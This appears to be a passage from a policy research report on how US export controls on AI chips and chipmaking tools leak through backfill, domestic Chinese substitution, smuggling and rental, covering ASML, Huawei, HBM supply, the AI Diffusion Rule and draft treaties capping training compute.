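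Production is also slow. SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend, while TSMC needs about three for similar chips, according to JP Morgan estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. So even with spare capacity and memory, Huawei would need most of a year to respond to a new American restriction.

SMIC cannot move beyond this level because it cannot buy extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML makes. It instead uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and exposes each layer several times, which takes longer and lowers yield. A 2015 Chinese government roadmap called for Chinese-made DUV immersion machines by 2025, a target China missed, and EUV machines by 2030. A Chinese company had reportedly built a DUV prototype that SMIC was testing in 2025, but Epoch AI does not expect advanced Chinese lithography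 machines until after 2030.

### ASML and Tokyo Electron

Until then, Chinese chipmakers need foreign tools, and backfill seems most likely in the supply of those tools. The United States restricted its toolmakers in October 2022, but the Netherlands and Japan adopted similar controls only the following year. Their controls left out many of the tools and customers that the American rules covered.

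The House Select Committee on the CCP obtained sales data from the five largest toolmakers: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands, and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Their combined sales to China rose by 66 per cent between 2022 and 2024, to $38 billion. The three American firms' sales to Chinese companies that were already on a US restricted list at the time fell by 56 per cent, to $786 million, while ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled theirs, to $4.2 billion.

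These percentages imply that the American firms lost about $1 billion of annual sales while the other two gained at least $2.8 billion. That gain overstates how much backfill replaced the lost sales. The lists grew during those years, so some of the increase is sales to existing customers that were newly listed. And $3 billion of the $4.2 billion went to ASML, whose main product has no American competitor. A Chinese factory that cannot buy an etching machine from Lam cannot use a lithography machine instead.

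Tokyo Electron is a better test because it competes directly with the American firms in etching and deposition (adding thin layers of material to a wafer). It sold $1.2 billion of equipment to listed companies in 2024, more than the three American firms combined. Some of those sales were probably backfill, though the committee's figures don't show which orders an American firm would otherwise have won.

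The committee also describes a shift in sales that involved no foreign competitor. Between 2023 and 2024, Lam's sales to companies already on a list fell by about $900 million. Its sales to Chinese companies that Washington had listed by February 2025, many only after they bought the tools, rose by $2 billion. The committee suspects that newer Chinese firms were taking over the role of the listed ones. It does not allege that Lam or any other toolmaker broke the law.

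For lithography, the more revealing change is in which machines ASML sold to China.

| China's share of ASML's unit sales | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUV immersion machines | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry (older) machines | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography machines | 29% | 44% | 59% |

In late 2023 the Dutch government restricted ASML's three best immersion models. Chinese orders for the two newest fell to zero, and orders for the next one down, the NXT:1980i, nearly tripled. Dutch and US rules barred sales of that model only to certain advanced factories. It can make the class of chips Huawei uses, though at lower yield. The restriction reduced the quality of the machines Chinese chipmakers bought but not the number.

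ASML explains the surge differently, saying it was working through a backlog of orders from Chinese customers it had "underserved" before 2022, according to Heise's *Lithography systems*. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* adds that Chinese companies bought early because they expected tighter rules. In July 2024 the head of ASML said Chinese companies were struggling to "digest" all the equipment, which suggests that many machines were still waiting to be installed. Stockpiled tools matter more than stockpiled memory because a lithography machine can produce chips for many years, whereas a stack of HBM goes into one chip.

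The surge in foreign toolmakers' sales to China now seems to be ending. China accounted for 33 per cent of ASML's revenue in 2025, according to Caixin's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026). The share fell from 36 per cent in the last quarter of 2025 to 19 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. Caixin's *ASML’s China Sales Slump as Export Curbs Bite* (2026) attributes the fall to US controls, but ASML had already forecast a decline as the backlog cleared. Tokyo Electron made more than 40 per cent of its sales in China in its 2025 financial year and expected about 35 per cent the next year (Tom’s Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped*).

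### Korean suppliers and American tools from Southeast Asia

Korean, Taiwanese and Israeli toolmakers also won Chinese customers from American competitors, according to an analysis reposted by The Republic of Agora (2024). The US foreign direct product rule gives Washington more power over these suppliers. Its controls on foreign-made chipmaking tools exempt 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, but cover tools made in Korea and Israel. For HBM, the main Korean response was Samsung's rush of sales just before the deadline.

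Trade statistics can make sales by American toolmakers look like sales by foreign competitors replacing them, because some American companies also make tools abroad. Applied Materials and KLA have factories in Singapore, and Lam's largest is in Malaysia. Chinese customs data in KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* show that imports of chipmaking tools directly from the United States fell by 34 per cent in 2025, to about $2 billion. Imports from Singapore rose by 17 per cent to $5.7 billion, and imports from Malaysia more than doubled to $3.4 billion. Imports from the two countries together rose by about $2.5 billion, while those from the United States fell by $1 billion.

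This shift began well before 2025. CSIS compares the three American firms' sales in China with tool exports from the United States to China. The two figures were nearly equal in 2016, but by 2024 sales were 3.1 times exports. People in the industry told CSIS that much of the early shift was a legal way to avoid rules that applied only to goods shipped from the United States. It took factory work away from the United States and did little to deprive China of tools.

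American rules remain stricter than those of allied countries. McGuire (2025) told Congress that Dutch and Japanese firms could still supply advanced Chinese factories with tools, parts and servicing that American firms were barred from providing. In April 2026 members of Congress from both parties introduced the MATCH Act to narrow this gap. The bill had not become law by late July, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Seeks to Extend Chip Equipment Controls to Maintenance* (2026).

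Huawei would provide a different kind of backfill if it sold AI chips to third countries that Washington had refused to supply. As long as memory supply limits Huawei's output, each chip it exports leaves one fewer for Chinese buyers. If Huawei had sent a tenth of its 2026 production abroad, it would have supplied other countries with the equivalent of 88,000 H100s, about 0.4 per cent of Nvidia's output.

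### What happened to individual firms

In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff study, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) examined what happens when the US government puts a Chinese company on an export control list. They collected 732 Chinese companies, universities and institutes from three such lists and found suppliers for 92 of them in a commercial database of business relationships. Their main comparison was between American firms that supplied a listed company and American firms in the same industry and size group whose Chinese customers were not on a list. It covered the three years before and after a listing.

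The American suppliers' share prices fell by an average of 2.5 per cent relative to the market within 20 days of a listing, or $857 million per firm and $130 billion in total. Their revenue fell by 8.6 per cent and their employment by 6.6 per cent. They found no significant number of replacement customers at home or in allied countries. *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, a later study by Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli, also finds an immediate drop in share prices and traces the losses to the mutual funds that held the shares.

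The suppliers also stopped selling to many Chinese companies that were not on any list, and won fewer new Chinese customers. Crosignani and colleagues think the suppliers feared that these companies would resell to the listed ones or end up on a list themselves. This caution works against leakage because it closes some routes for diversion before anyone uses them. It also blocks sales that the government never meant to restrict.

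The listed Chinese companies fared better. Compared with other Chinese companies, they ended more relationships with American suppliers but formed new ones with Chinese suppliers, so their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Revenue also rose at their existing suppliers outside China and the United States, especially those in countries allied with the United States, but these suppliers' profits did not rise by a statistically significant amount.

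This is good evidence that domestic substitution and backfill both happen, but it isn't enough to calculate a leakage rate. The database counts relationships rather than goods, so a company that replaces an American chip designer with a Chinese one has the same number of suppliers even if the new chips are half as fast. The revenue figures for foreign suppliers cover all their sales, not just those to listed companies. The lists also include universities, telecoms firms and many others whose purchases may be easier to replace than AI chips or the tools to make them.

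### Do the controls speed up Chinese production?

Critics of the controls argue that they created a protected market for Chinese suppliers. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* makes this case, citing public investment, government purchasing rules, and companies' new fear of relying on foreign supplies. In 2019, for example, the memory maker YMTC assigned more than 800 people, some from its suppliers, to work full-time on removing American technology from its production. No significant US controls applied to YMTC at the time, but it was reacting to US action against the telecoms company ZTE a year earlier.

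Chinese toolmakers have grown quickly since then. They supplied 6 per cent of the equipment that Chinese factories bought in 2020 and 14 per cent in 2023, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. By 2025 their share had passed 30 per cent, Tom's Hardware reports. These figures may not be comparable, since CSIS puts the 2023 share at 9.6 per cent.

The usual reply is that Beijing wanted a domestic chip industry anyway. Its 2015 roadmap called for Chinese toolmakers to supply 50 per cent of the domestic market in some categories by 2020. China's main state chip fund raised a total of $52 billion in 2014 and 2019, before the broad controls of 2022, and $48 billion in its latest round. Research spending at the largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew rapidly from 2015 but has grown more slowly since 2021, whereas a boom caused by the 2022 controls would have made it grow faster.

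The timing doesn't settle the question. The action against ZTE came in 2018, so spending in 2019 or 2021 may already have been a response to American policy. The slowdown after 2021 could mean that Chinese toolmakers had all the money they could use, or that their customers were stockpiling foreign machines. CSIS considers both readings plausible.

Across products, technical difficulty seems to predict Chinese progress better than the presence of controls does. China came to dominate solar cells and the equipment to make them without any American controls on that equipment. Within chipmaking, it has gained most in tools that are easier to build. Chinese firms have almost 70 per cent of the market for one group of simple test tools, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, but they still have no commercial rival to ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines. Even so,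 the controls probably made Chinese buyers more determined to use local suppliers and so brought forward some sales of simpler tools.

For AI chips, the effect also depends on which controls are considered. The ban on Nvidia's best chips gives Huawei customers, but the controls on HBM, lithography and TSMC's services deny it the inputs it needs to supply them. Without any of these controls, Huawei could have ordered dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung every year, as it did briefly in 2024, and would probably be making more and better AI chips than it does now. Compared with that scenario, the controls as a whole have reduced the supply of Huawei chips, so domestic substitution offsets none of the withheld Nvidia sales.

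Some of Huawei's output may count as leakage when compared with a world in which only the ban on Nvidia's chips disappeared. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for 80 per cent of China's production of AI computing power, which implies a national total of 1.1 million H100e in 2026. If the ban denied Chinese firms a tenth to a quarter of Nvidia's output, they lost 2.3 million to 5.8 million H100e. If none of the Chinese chips would have existed without the ban, the leakage rate from domestic substitution is 0.19 to 0.48. If half would have existed anyway, it is 0.10 to 0.24. The true rate is probably lower, because Beijing would have supported Huawei in any case and scarce memory prevents Huawei from making many extra chips. Some of this output also contains smuggled parts, so it overlaps with diversion.

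### Do Nvidia's sales add to Chinese output or replace it?

Whether the United States should let Nvidia sell in China depends partly on whether those sales would replace Huawei's. If each Nvidia chip took a sale from Huawei, granting licences would do the United States little harm and would weaken a rival. But if Huawei sells every chip it can make anyway, each Nvidia chip adds to the total available to Chinese developers.

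In the short run, the second view is much closer to the truth. The supply of memory limits how many chips Huawei can make, so a Chinese company that buys from Nvidia leaves an Ascend chip for another buyer. An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so the roughly 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 equal two-thirds of Huawei's production for the year in computing power. CFR calculates that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

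The argument that selling Western chips to China displaces Chinese production is stronger over a longer period, and it rests mainly on software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training whenever they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and buggy. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips with Huawei engineers on site, failed to complete a run and went back to Nvidia. Plentiful Nvidia imports, like rented chips, would take away customers who could help Huawei find such faults, but the state would still back Huawei. CSIS compares selling China chips to selling it nuclear submarines, which China would buy and copy while still building its own.

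Beijing itself also limits purchases, as the H200s held up in Hong Kong show. In 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero, according to Tom's Hardware. Some licensed sales followed later that year.

If Beijing admits only the Nvidia chips that Huawei cannot replace, American sales will add to China's supply but take almost no sales from Huawei, whichever chips Washington licenses. When a Chinese company buys a Huawei Ascend chip because its own government has blocked Nvidia's H200, the purchase is a result of Chinese trade protection rather than leakage from the American controls, although fear of another American cut-off may be one reason for that policy.

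## How a concentrated supply chain changes leakage

Several stages of making an AI chip have only one to three suppliers worldwide, and these are companies rather than countries. Coffee, tin and rubber had more producers. In the mid-1980s, it took 50 exporting countries to bring 99 per cent of the world's coffee production under one agreement. Tin had at least five important producing countries, and two of them, Bolivia and Brazil, stayed outside the Tin Council's last agreement. Most rubber in the 1920s came from British and Dutch colonies, but it was grown on a great many plantations and smallholdings.

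### Suppliers at each stage

ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines (International Business Times, *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030*, 2026). It sold 17 of them in the third quarter of 2026 for €4.1 billion, or about €240 million each (Tom's Hardware, *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity*, 2026).

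Three companies, TSMC, Samsung and Intel, can fabricate the most advanced logic chips. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Samsung and Intel brought 2-nanometre chips, the newest generation, to market before TSMC. However, TSMC fabricates nearly all of the leading American AI chips. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives it 72.5 per cent of the revenue of foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. That figure includes older kinds of chip, so TSMC's share of the most advanced ones is probably higher. IDC (2026) expects TSMC to have only 44 per cent of the market this year, but that figure is apparently lower because IDC also counts companies that make chips to their own designs.

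Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) lists three suppliers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for the second quarter of 2026. SK Hynix's share had fallen from 64 to 50 per cent in a year, while Samsung's had more than doubled to 33 per cent.

TSMC also packages the leading AI chips, using a process called CoWoS. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon took nearly all of its CoWoS output in late 2024 and early 2025. They still take 80 to 85 per cent, even though TSMC has expanded quickly.

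Concentration in chip design is harder to measure. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics processors at over 90 per cent, but that figure is old and leaves out custom chips such as Google's TPUs. Memory use is a better guide. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips were using over 75 per cent of the world's HBM by the end of 2025. Google has been catching up. Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, while Nvidia's estimated output for the year averages just under 6 million a quarter.

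| Stage | Main suppliers | Leading Chinese producer |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML, 100% | none |
| Advanced fabrication | TSMC, Samsung, Intel (TSMC has 72.5% of all foundry revenue) | SMIC, 5.4% of all foundry revenue |
| HBM | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | CXMT, too small to be listed |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | no comparable figure |
| Design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon | Huawei, under 4% of Nvidia's output |

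The AI supply chain is more concentrated than the one for nuclear technology. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, cites a count of 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group (a club of exporting states) controls. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Belfield adds that the AI companies are all in the United States or places friendly to it (Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea), so only a few governments would have to join a restriction.

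### The leakage formula with few outsiders

If all of those governments agreed to cap the supply of AI chips, the outsiders would be mainly Chinese companies, which will make the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s in 2026. Nvidia will make about 23 million, and Broadcom shipped roughly 3 million for Google in the second and third quarters alone. The outsiders' share of world output, s, is therefore about 4 per cent.

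The table applies the earlier quota formula to that share. The elasticities are illustrative rather than measured, and the demand elasticity is 0.4 throughout. The first row repeats the commodity example for comparison.

| Outsiders' share (s) | Outsiders' supply elasticity (ε) | Leakage rate | Price rise for each 1% withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 | 50% | 1.25% |
| 4% | 1 | 9% | 2.3% |
| 4% | 0.2 | 2% | 2.5% |
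| 4% | 10 | 50% | 1.25% |

Cutting the outsiders' share from 40 to 4 per cent reduces leakage from 50 to 9 per cent. If outsiders also find it hard to expand, because they lack memory or tools, leakage falls to 2 per cent. The last row represents the market after years of subsidised expansion, when outsiders can respond much more strongly to higher prices. Leakage is then 50 per cent again, because the formula depends on s multiplied by ε, and 4 per cent times 10 equals 40 per cent times 1.

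An elasticity of 10 is a demanding assumption. If participants withdrew a tenth of world output, the price would rise by about 12.5 per cent and outsiders would have to increase production by 125 per cent, although the formula behind these figures is meant for small changes. Huawei could not expand that much soon with the memory it has. But if outsiders' share grew to 20 per cent, an elasticity of 2 would be enough to produce the same leakage rate.

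The last column of the table shows that when outsiders can add little supply, the price rises almost twice as much as in the commodity example. Leakage is low in the first years, but the higher price increases the reward for anyone who manages to enter the market.

These results apply to a quota. Under a ban on sales to China, a concentrated supply chain reduces leakage by limiting backfill and domestic substitution. It has much less effect on smuggling and rental, which use chips that the restricted companies have already made.

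### Why new supply is slow to appear

An AI chip can't be finished without all of its parts, so a country that can make logic dies for 500,000 chips but memory for only 100,000 can finish only 100,000 chips. A subsidy that doubled its output of dies would not raise that number. The industry's supply elasticity is therefore close to that of its scarcest input. This is why memory limits Huawei's output even though SMIC apparently has spare fabrication capacity.

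Engineers can work on several stages at once, so the time needed to replace the whole chain depends on the slowest stage. For China, that is probably EUV lithography. Sastry and colleagues point out that EUV machines took several decades and billions of dollars to develop. Even ASML, which already sold EUV machines, took almost ten years to release its latest version. According to its annual report, ASML spent €4.7 billion on research and development in 2025 and bought from 5,100 suppliers. A Chinese competitor would also need substitutes for many of those suppliers.

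The established companies cannot expand quickly either, and hardly any supplier currently has spare capacity for backfill. ASML expects demand to exceed its planned supply in both 2027 and 2028. All three HBM makers are effectively sold out, and Epoch AI reports that large customers have offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including the EUV machines.

Logic wafers are a partial exception. The four American designers used only about 11 per cent of advanced logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, which counts only TSMC's 3- to 5-nanometre production. Makers of phone and PC chips used most of the rest, so an AI chip designer could get more wafers by outbidding them, without waiting for a new factory. The same four designers were already using nearly all of the world's HBM supply by late 2025, so a restriction on HBM should leak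 less in its first years than one on logic wafers.

A target country does not have to copy every stage of the supply chain exactly. SMIC, for example, already makes chips without EUV lithography. The country also does not have to replace anything that participating countries still sell to it. China accounted for 23 per cent of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter of 2026, so older lithography machines are a chokepoint that governments have only partly closed.

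### Few producers, many owners

Concentration makes production easy to supervise. An official tracking every new EUV machine would have had 17 to trace in the third quarter of 2026. Chipmakers also depend on ASML to maintain and update their machines, so a diverted machine would probably soon stop working well.

Belfield suggests a registry of advanced chips that could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. These reports would cover the manufacture of most AI chips and some of the largest buyers. But the servers in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases allegedly passed through smaller companies in Southeast Asia that are not among the six. To detect such diversion, a registry would have to follow each chip through every later sale, and Nvidia alone will make about 5.9 million chips this year.

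AI servers are also small for their value. The 30 servers that Malaysian customs officers seized in October 2026 were worth $12.2 million, or about $400,000 each. Coffee worth that much would have weighed about 4,400 tonnes at the price members of the coffee agreement paid in 1983, without adjusting for inflation. HBM is smaller still, and smugglers have apparently brought it into China even though only three companies make it in volume.

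Ownership is fairly concentrated, with 72 per cent of the computing power added since 2022 in the United States, about 10 per cent in China and 18 per cent in other countries. If smugglers moved a tenth of the chips in those other countries to China, China's computing power would rise by 18 per cent.

Because chips last for years, a server that a Malaysian company buys lawfully in 2026 could still go to China in 2028. Each year's sales add to the stock that smugglers can draw on, whereas people drink most coffee soon after buying it. Belfield points out, however, that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because new generations soon make them outdated. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the world's total grows at that rate, a stockpile holding 10 per cent of it would hold only 4 per cent a year later and 1.6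 per cent after two years. Smugglers therefore have to keep bringing in new chips to maintain China's share, which gives investigators more chances to catch them. The old chips still work, though, and can train models that were advanced a year or two earlier.

Belfield wrote in 2024 that most assessments found diversion "relatively small and insignificant". Epoch AI's later median estimate was that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power by the end of 2025, which suggests that those assessments were too optimistic. The number of chip manufacturers had not grown in the meantime.

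### When an allied government refuses

Because there are so few suppliers, a restriction needs few participants, but losing almost any of them would seriously weaken it. The coffee agreement's quotas would still have covered almost all production if one small exporter had left. But if South Korea stayed out of a quota on HBM, companies outside the quota would make about 83 per cent of the world's supply. With the same elasticities as in the commodity example, leakage would be 67 per cent. With a supply elasticity of 0.2, which is more realistic while production lines are full, it would still be 29 per cent. If South Korea joined, the outsiders' share would be close to zero.

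US allies have fewer legal tools for controlling exports than Washington does. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* finds that none has a real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad. Japan can restrict sales to named companies, but its list covers only those linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international forum for controlling dual-use technology, needs unanimous agreement to add an item, so Russia, as a member, can block additions. Adding an item can take up to three years.

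The Netherlands and Japan nevertheless found the authority in existing laws to restrict chipmaking tools in 2023. CSIS therefore concludes that weak legal authority cannot fully explain why allied controls are looser. Governments must also be willing to use their powers, and Chinese officials have repeatedly threatened countries that consider joining the American controls.

The current dispute over the MATCH Act is about that willingness. The Senate version would first give Washington 150 days, with a possible extension of up to 90 days, to negotiate comparable restrictions with allies. If diplomacy failed and further delay would harm national security, the Commerce Department would have to restrict certain equipment from foreign manufacturers itself. The restrictions would cover repairs and software updates for machines at designated Chinese factories. Sponsors hope to pass the bill as part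 of the annual defence act.

The Dutch government has said it is unacceptable between partners for the bill to cover ASML's sales to China (Stanciuc 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). A week later, the Dutch foreign minister said during a visit to Beijing that his government was working to stop the bill from passing (Zhang 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*).

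The Netherlands has a lot to lose. China accounted for 29.1 per cent of ASML's sales in 2025, or about €9.5 billion, and ASML expects the share to fall to about 20 per cent in 2026. But ASML's total sales are growing so fast that 20 per cent would still be about €9 billion, so its sales to China would fall much less than the share suggests. Caixin gives a higher share for 2025, 33 per cent, which probably covers only machines and not servicing.

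That €9 billion is an upper limit on ASML's annual loss from the bill, which would not cover every machine or every Chinese factory. The loss would probably be much smaller while ASML has more orders than it can fill, at least for machines that customers elsewhere also want. Similarly, American demand for HBM soon replaced the Chinese sales that US controls had stopped. If demand for AI chips fell, the controls would cost allies more, because Dutch and Korean companies would want their Chinese customers back, and their governments would have more reason to relax the controls.

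American companies might gain from the same bill, because it would stop foreign rivals from making sales that US rules already forbid American companies to make. The sponsors describe this as fair competition. A Dutch official could reasonably see it as asking the Netherlands to accept lost sales, as Washington has for its own companies, for a policy that Washington designed.

### Paying for a replacement

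Chinese planners can see which company could stop them from making advanced chips. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October 2026 that losing access to the company's tools would give China "a lot more motivation" but that China still had a very long way to go, according to Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is ‘Pretty Low’* (2026). ASML's chief financial officer argued that the MATCH Act would accelerate Chinese development. The company benefits commercially if investors believe competition is distant and governments believe controls will bring it closer, but both claims could be true.

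The extended leakage formula shows how much the second claim could matter. It includes a term, *a*, for output that a government adds because of the restriction, regardless of price. With an outside share of 4 per cent and a supply elasticity of 0.2, the price response causes leakage of 2 per cent. If *a* is 0.1, total leakage is about 12 per cent, and most of it comes from political decisions. In a concentrated market, estimates based on how companies respond to prices can therefore miss the largest part of leakage. That part may also take years to appear, as it would if the Chinese government paid for an EUV programme that produced nothing until the 2030s.

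Shortages can finance new competitors even without a subsidy. According to Counterpoint Research, CXMT's share of the ordinary memory market (DRAM) rose from 4 to 10 per cent in the year to mid-2026, while the market grew by 385 per cent. If both figures refer to revenue, CXMT's memory sales were roughly 12 times as high as a year earlier. It can invest some of that money in HBM. Memory was scarce worldwide, so the export controls did not cause most of this windfall, and not all of the resulting HBM would count as leakage.

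A government that cuts off sales also can no longer use low prices to deter new producers. Chinese companies have a guaranteed market for whatever they manage to make, which Molycorp did not have when rare earth prices collapsed.

### More efficient algorithms

Better algorithms also let developers train a model to a given standard with less computing power, and so with fewer chips. Export controls cannot easily keep these algorithms from spreading. Sastry and colleagues contrast chips, which a government can physically withhold, with algorithms and trained models, which people can copy and share.

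When algorithms quickly become more efficient, a shortage of chips delays a particular capability instead of preventing it. Suppose a control leaves Chinese developers with a quarter of the chips they would otherwise have, and algorithms become twice as efficient every year. If the number of chips stayed the same, the developers would reach any given result two years later than without the control. If their computing power also grew 2.5 times a year, the combined growth would be fivefold and the delay would be about ten months. The rate of algorithmic progress in this example is invented, but the reasoning holds for other rates.

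If American and Chinese developers use the same algorithms but the Americans have four times as many chips, the Americans keep a fourfold advantage in effective computing power. Controls meant to keep China behind the United States can therefore still work after controls meant to keep China below a fixed level of capability have failed.

Belfield expects controls to encourage research into methods that need less computing power, and DeepSeek is the usual example. CSIS notes that DeepSeek trained its R1 model on Nvidia H800 chips, which the United States did not restrict until October 2023, and that the result far exceeded what financial analysts had expected of a Chinese company. The case shows how much a capable developer could do with older chips, but it does not show that the controls caused DeepSeek's efficiency, because every developer saves money by using fewer chips.

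Efficiency gains, like the oil refiners' savings of lanthanum, are not leakage, because they add no supply. In the quota formula, buyers who can easily economise have a higher demand elasticity, which lowers the leakage rate. With a 4 per cent outside share and a supply elasticity of 1, raising the demand elasticity from 0.4 to 0.8 reduces leakage from 9 to about 5 per cent. The restriction then holds back more chips, though each missing chip limits developers less.

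Better hardware partly offsets this. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6 times in a year while rated computing power grew 2.6 times. The capacity estimate accounts for memory and the connections between chips as well as speed. Companies that can buy the newest chips gain most from those improvements, while Chinese developers who rely on Huawei's slower memory gain less.

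## Quotas on chips and compute and their treatment of outsiders

No government has ever enforced a quota on AI compute. The evidence on how one might leak comes from an abandoned US rule, drafts of treaties, arguments among experts and one computer simulation. (Washington's ceiling on licensed H200 sales to China applies to one product and one country, and Nvidia can still make as many chips as it likes.)

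### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025 and gave companies until 15 May to comply. The rule divided countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, could import advanced AI chips almost freely. BIS would normally refuse licences for China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo. The middle tier contained about 150 countries, including India, Israel, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and Switzerland.

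Each middle-tier country had a basic cap of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, for the three years from 2025 to 2027. A government that reached a security agreement with the United States could double its cap. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer per year, did not count towards the cap.

Companies that passed a security review had separate and much higher limits. A company with approval for one country could have installed the equivalent of up to 320,000 H100s there by the end of 2027. A cloud company based in the United States or an allied country could have kept up to 7 per cent of its AI computing power in any one middle-tier country, and up to 25 per cent in all countries outside the top tier combined.

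The caps were meant to reduce diversion by leaving fewer spare chips in the countries that smugglers use. The 136,000 chips that Megaspeed reportedly imported are nearly three times the basic cap for one country over three years. A cap also gives the government a reason to police local traders, because every chip smuggled to China uses up part of the country's allowance. The exemption for small orders weakened the caps, since ten shell companies could together have imported 17,000 H100s a year without any of them counting toward the cap.

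Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued in February 2025 that capped countries would turn to Chinese suppliers, which would be backfill, as the term is used for other restrictions. The usual reply was that China had few chips to sell, and later figures support it. Replacing the 700,000 H100e of new capacity that ChinaTalk counted in Johor and Batam would take about four-fifths of Huawei's production for 2026, and Chinese developers want the same chips.

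The objection is more convincing for small purchases. Huawei could spare 20,000 chips for a government that Beijing wanted to please, and the diplomatic effect might be larger than the loss of American sales. But a country that wanted only 20,000 chips could have bought them from Nvidia under the cap. The caps would have mattered mainly to the few middle-tier countries building very large data centres, and Huawei was least able to supply those.

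On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It objected that the rule burdened American companies and offended countries in the middle tier. Nobody can therefore measure how much the caps would have reduced smuggling, or how many customers they would have sent to Huawei.

### Three treaty drafts

The Diffusion Rule would have limited where chips went. Some researchers want a treaty that limits AI development in every country, including the United States.

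*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and believe that AI much more capable than humans could cause human extinction. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "pause button", a set of controls that governments could use to stop large training runs.

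| Draft | Main limits | Who monitors | States that stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | No training run above 10²⁴ operations, and no more than 16 H100e outside monitored sites | A technical body under a US–China council, plus both countries' own inspectors and intelligence agencies | Members deny them AI chips and the means to make them |
| Belfield | Imports of advanced chips only for states with certified AI regulation | An International AI Agency | No imports of advanced chips |
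| Al Ramiah and colleagues | National quotas on chip production, with limits on buyers and training runs | National regulators and international inspectors | No separate rules, but export controls would limit what they could buy |

Only the pause button is strictly a supply quota. Producing countries would divide a global total among their chipmakers, as OPEC does with oil, and each chipmaker would need a licence. Inspectors would compare factory records with a digital log of every batch of wafers. A company that exceeded its quota could lose access to lithography machines, design software and other inputs.

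Scher and colleagues propose limiting how people use chips rather than how many they make. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The limit of 16 H100-equivalents would make a secret run very slow, since 16 H100s at full speed would need two years to carry out 10²⁴ operations.

A leakage rate that would count as a success for an export ban could defeat such a treaty's limit on training. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of the total. About 300 H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in 100 days. That is an eighth of the number in one reported smuggling deal, and about one in 2,000 of the H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had taken into China by the end of 2025.

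The number of chips needed would also fall over time. If past trends continue, better algorithms will cut the operations needed for a given result by two-thirds each year. After three years, the same result would take 11 chips instead of 300, which is below the limit for unmonitored sites. The draft therefore also bans research that would make training more efficient, although Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is usually a bad idea.

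Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China would not accept it as an ordinary member. Scher and colleagues suggest copying an arrangement from nuclear policy. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities.

### States that leave or build their own plants

Under the draft treaty, a state that left the coalition would become a non-party, so members would stop selling it chips and chipmaking tools. It would still have the chips it already owned. If it used them to work towards the kind of AI the treaty forbids, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could then act to disrupt the project.

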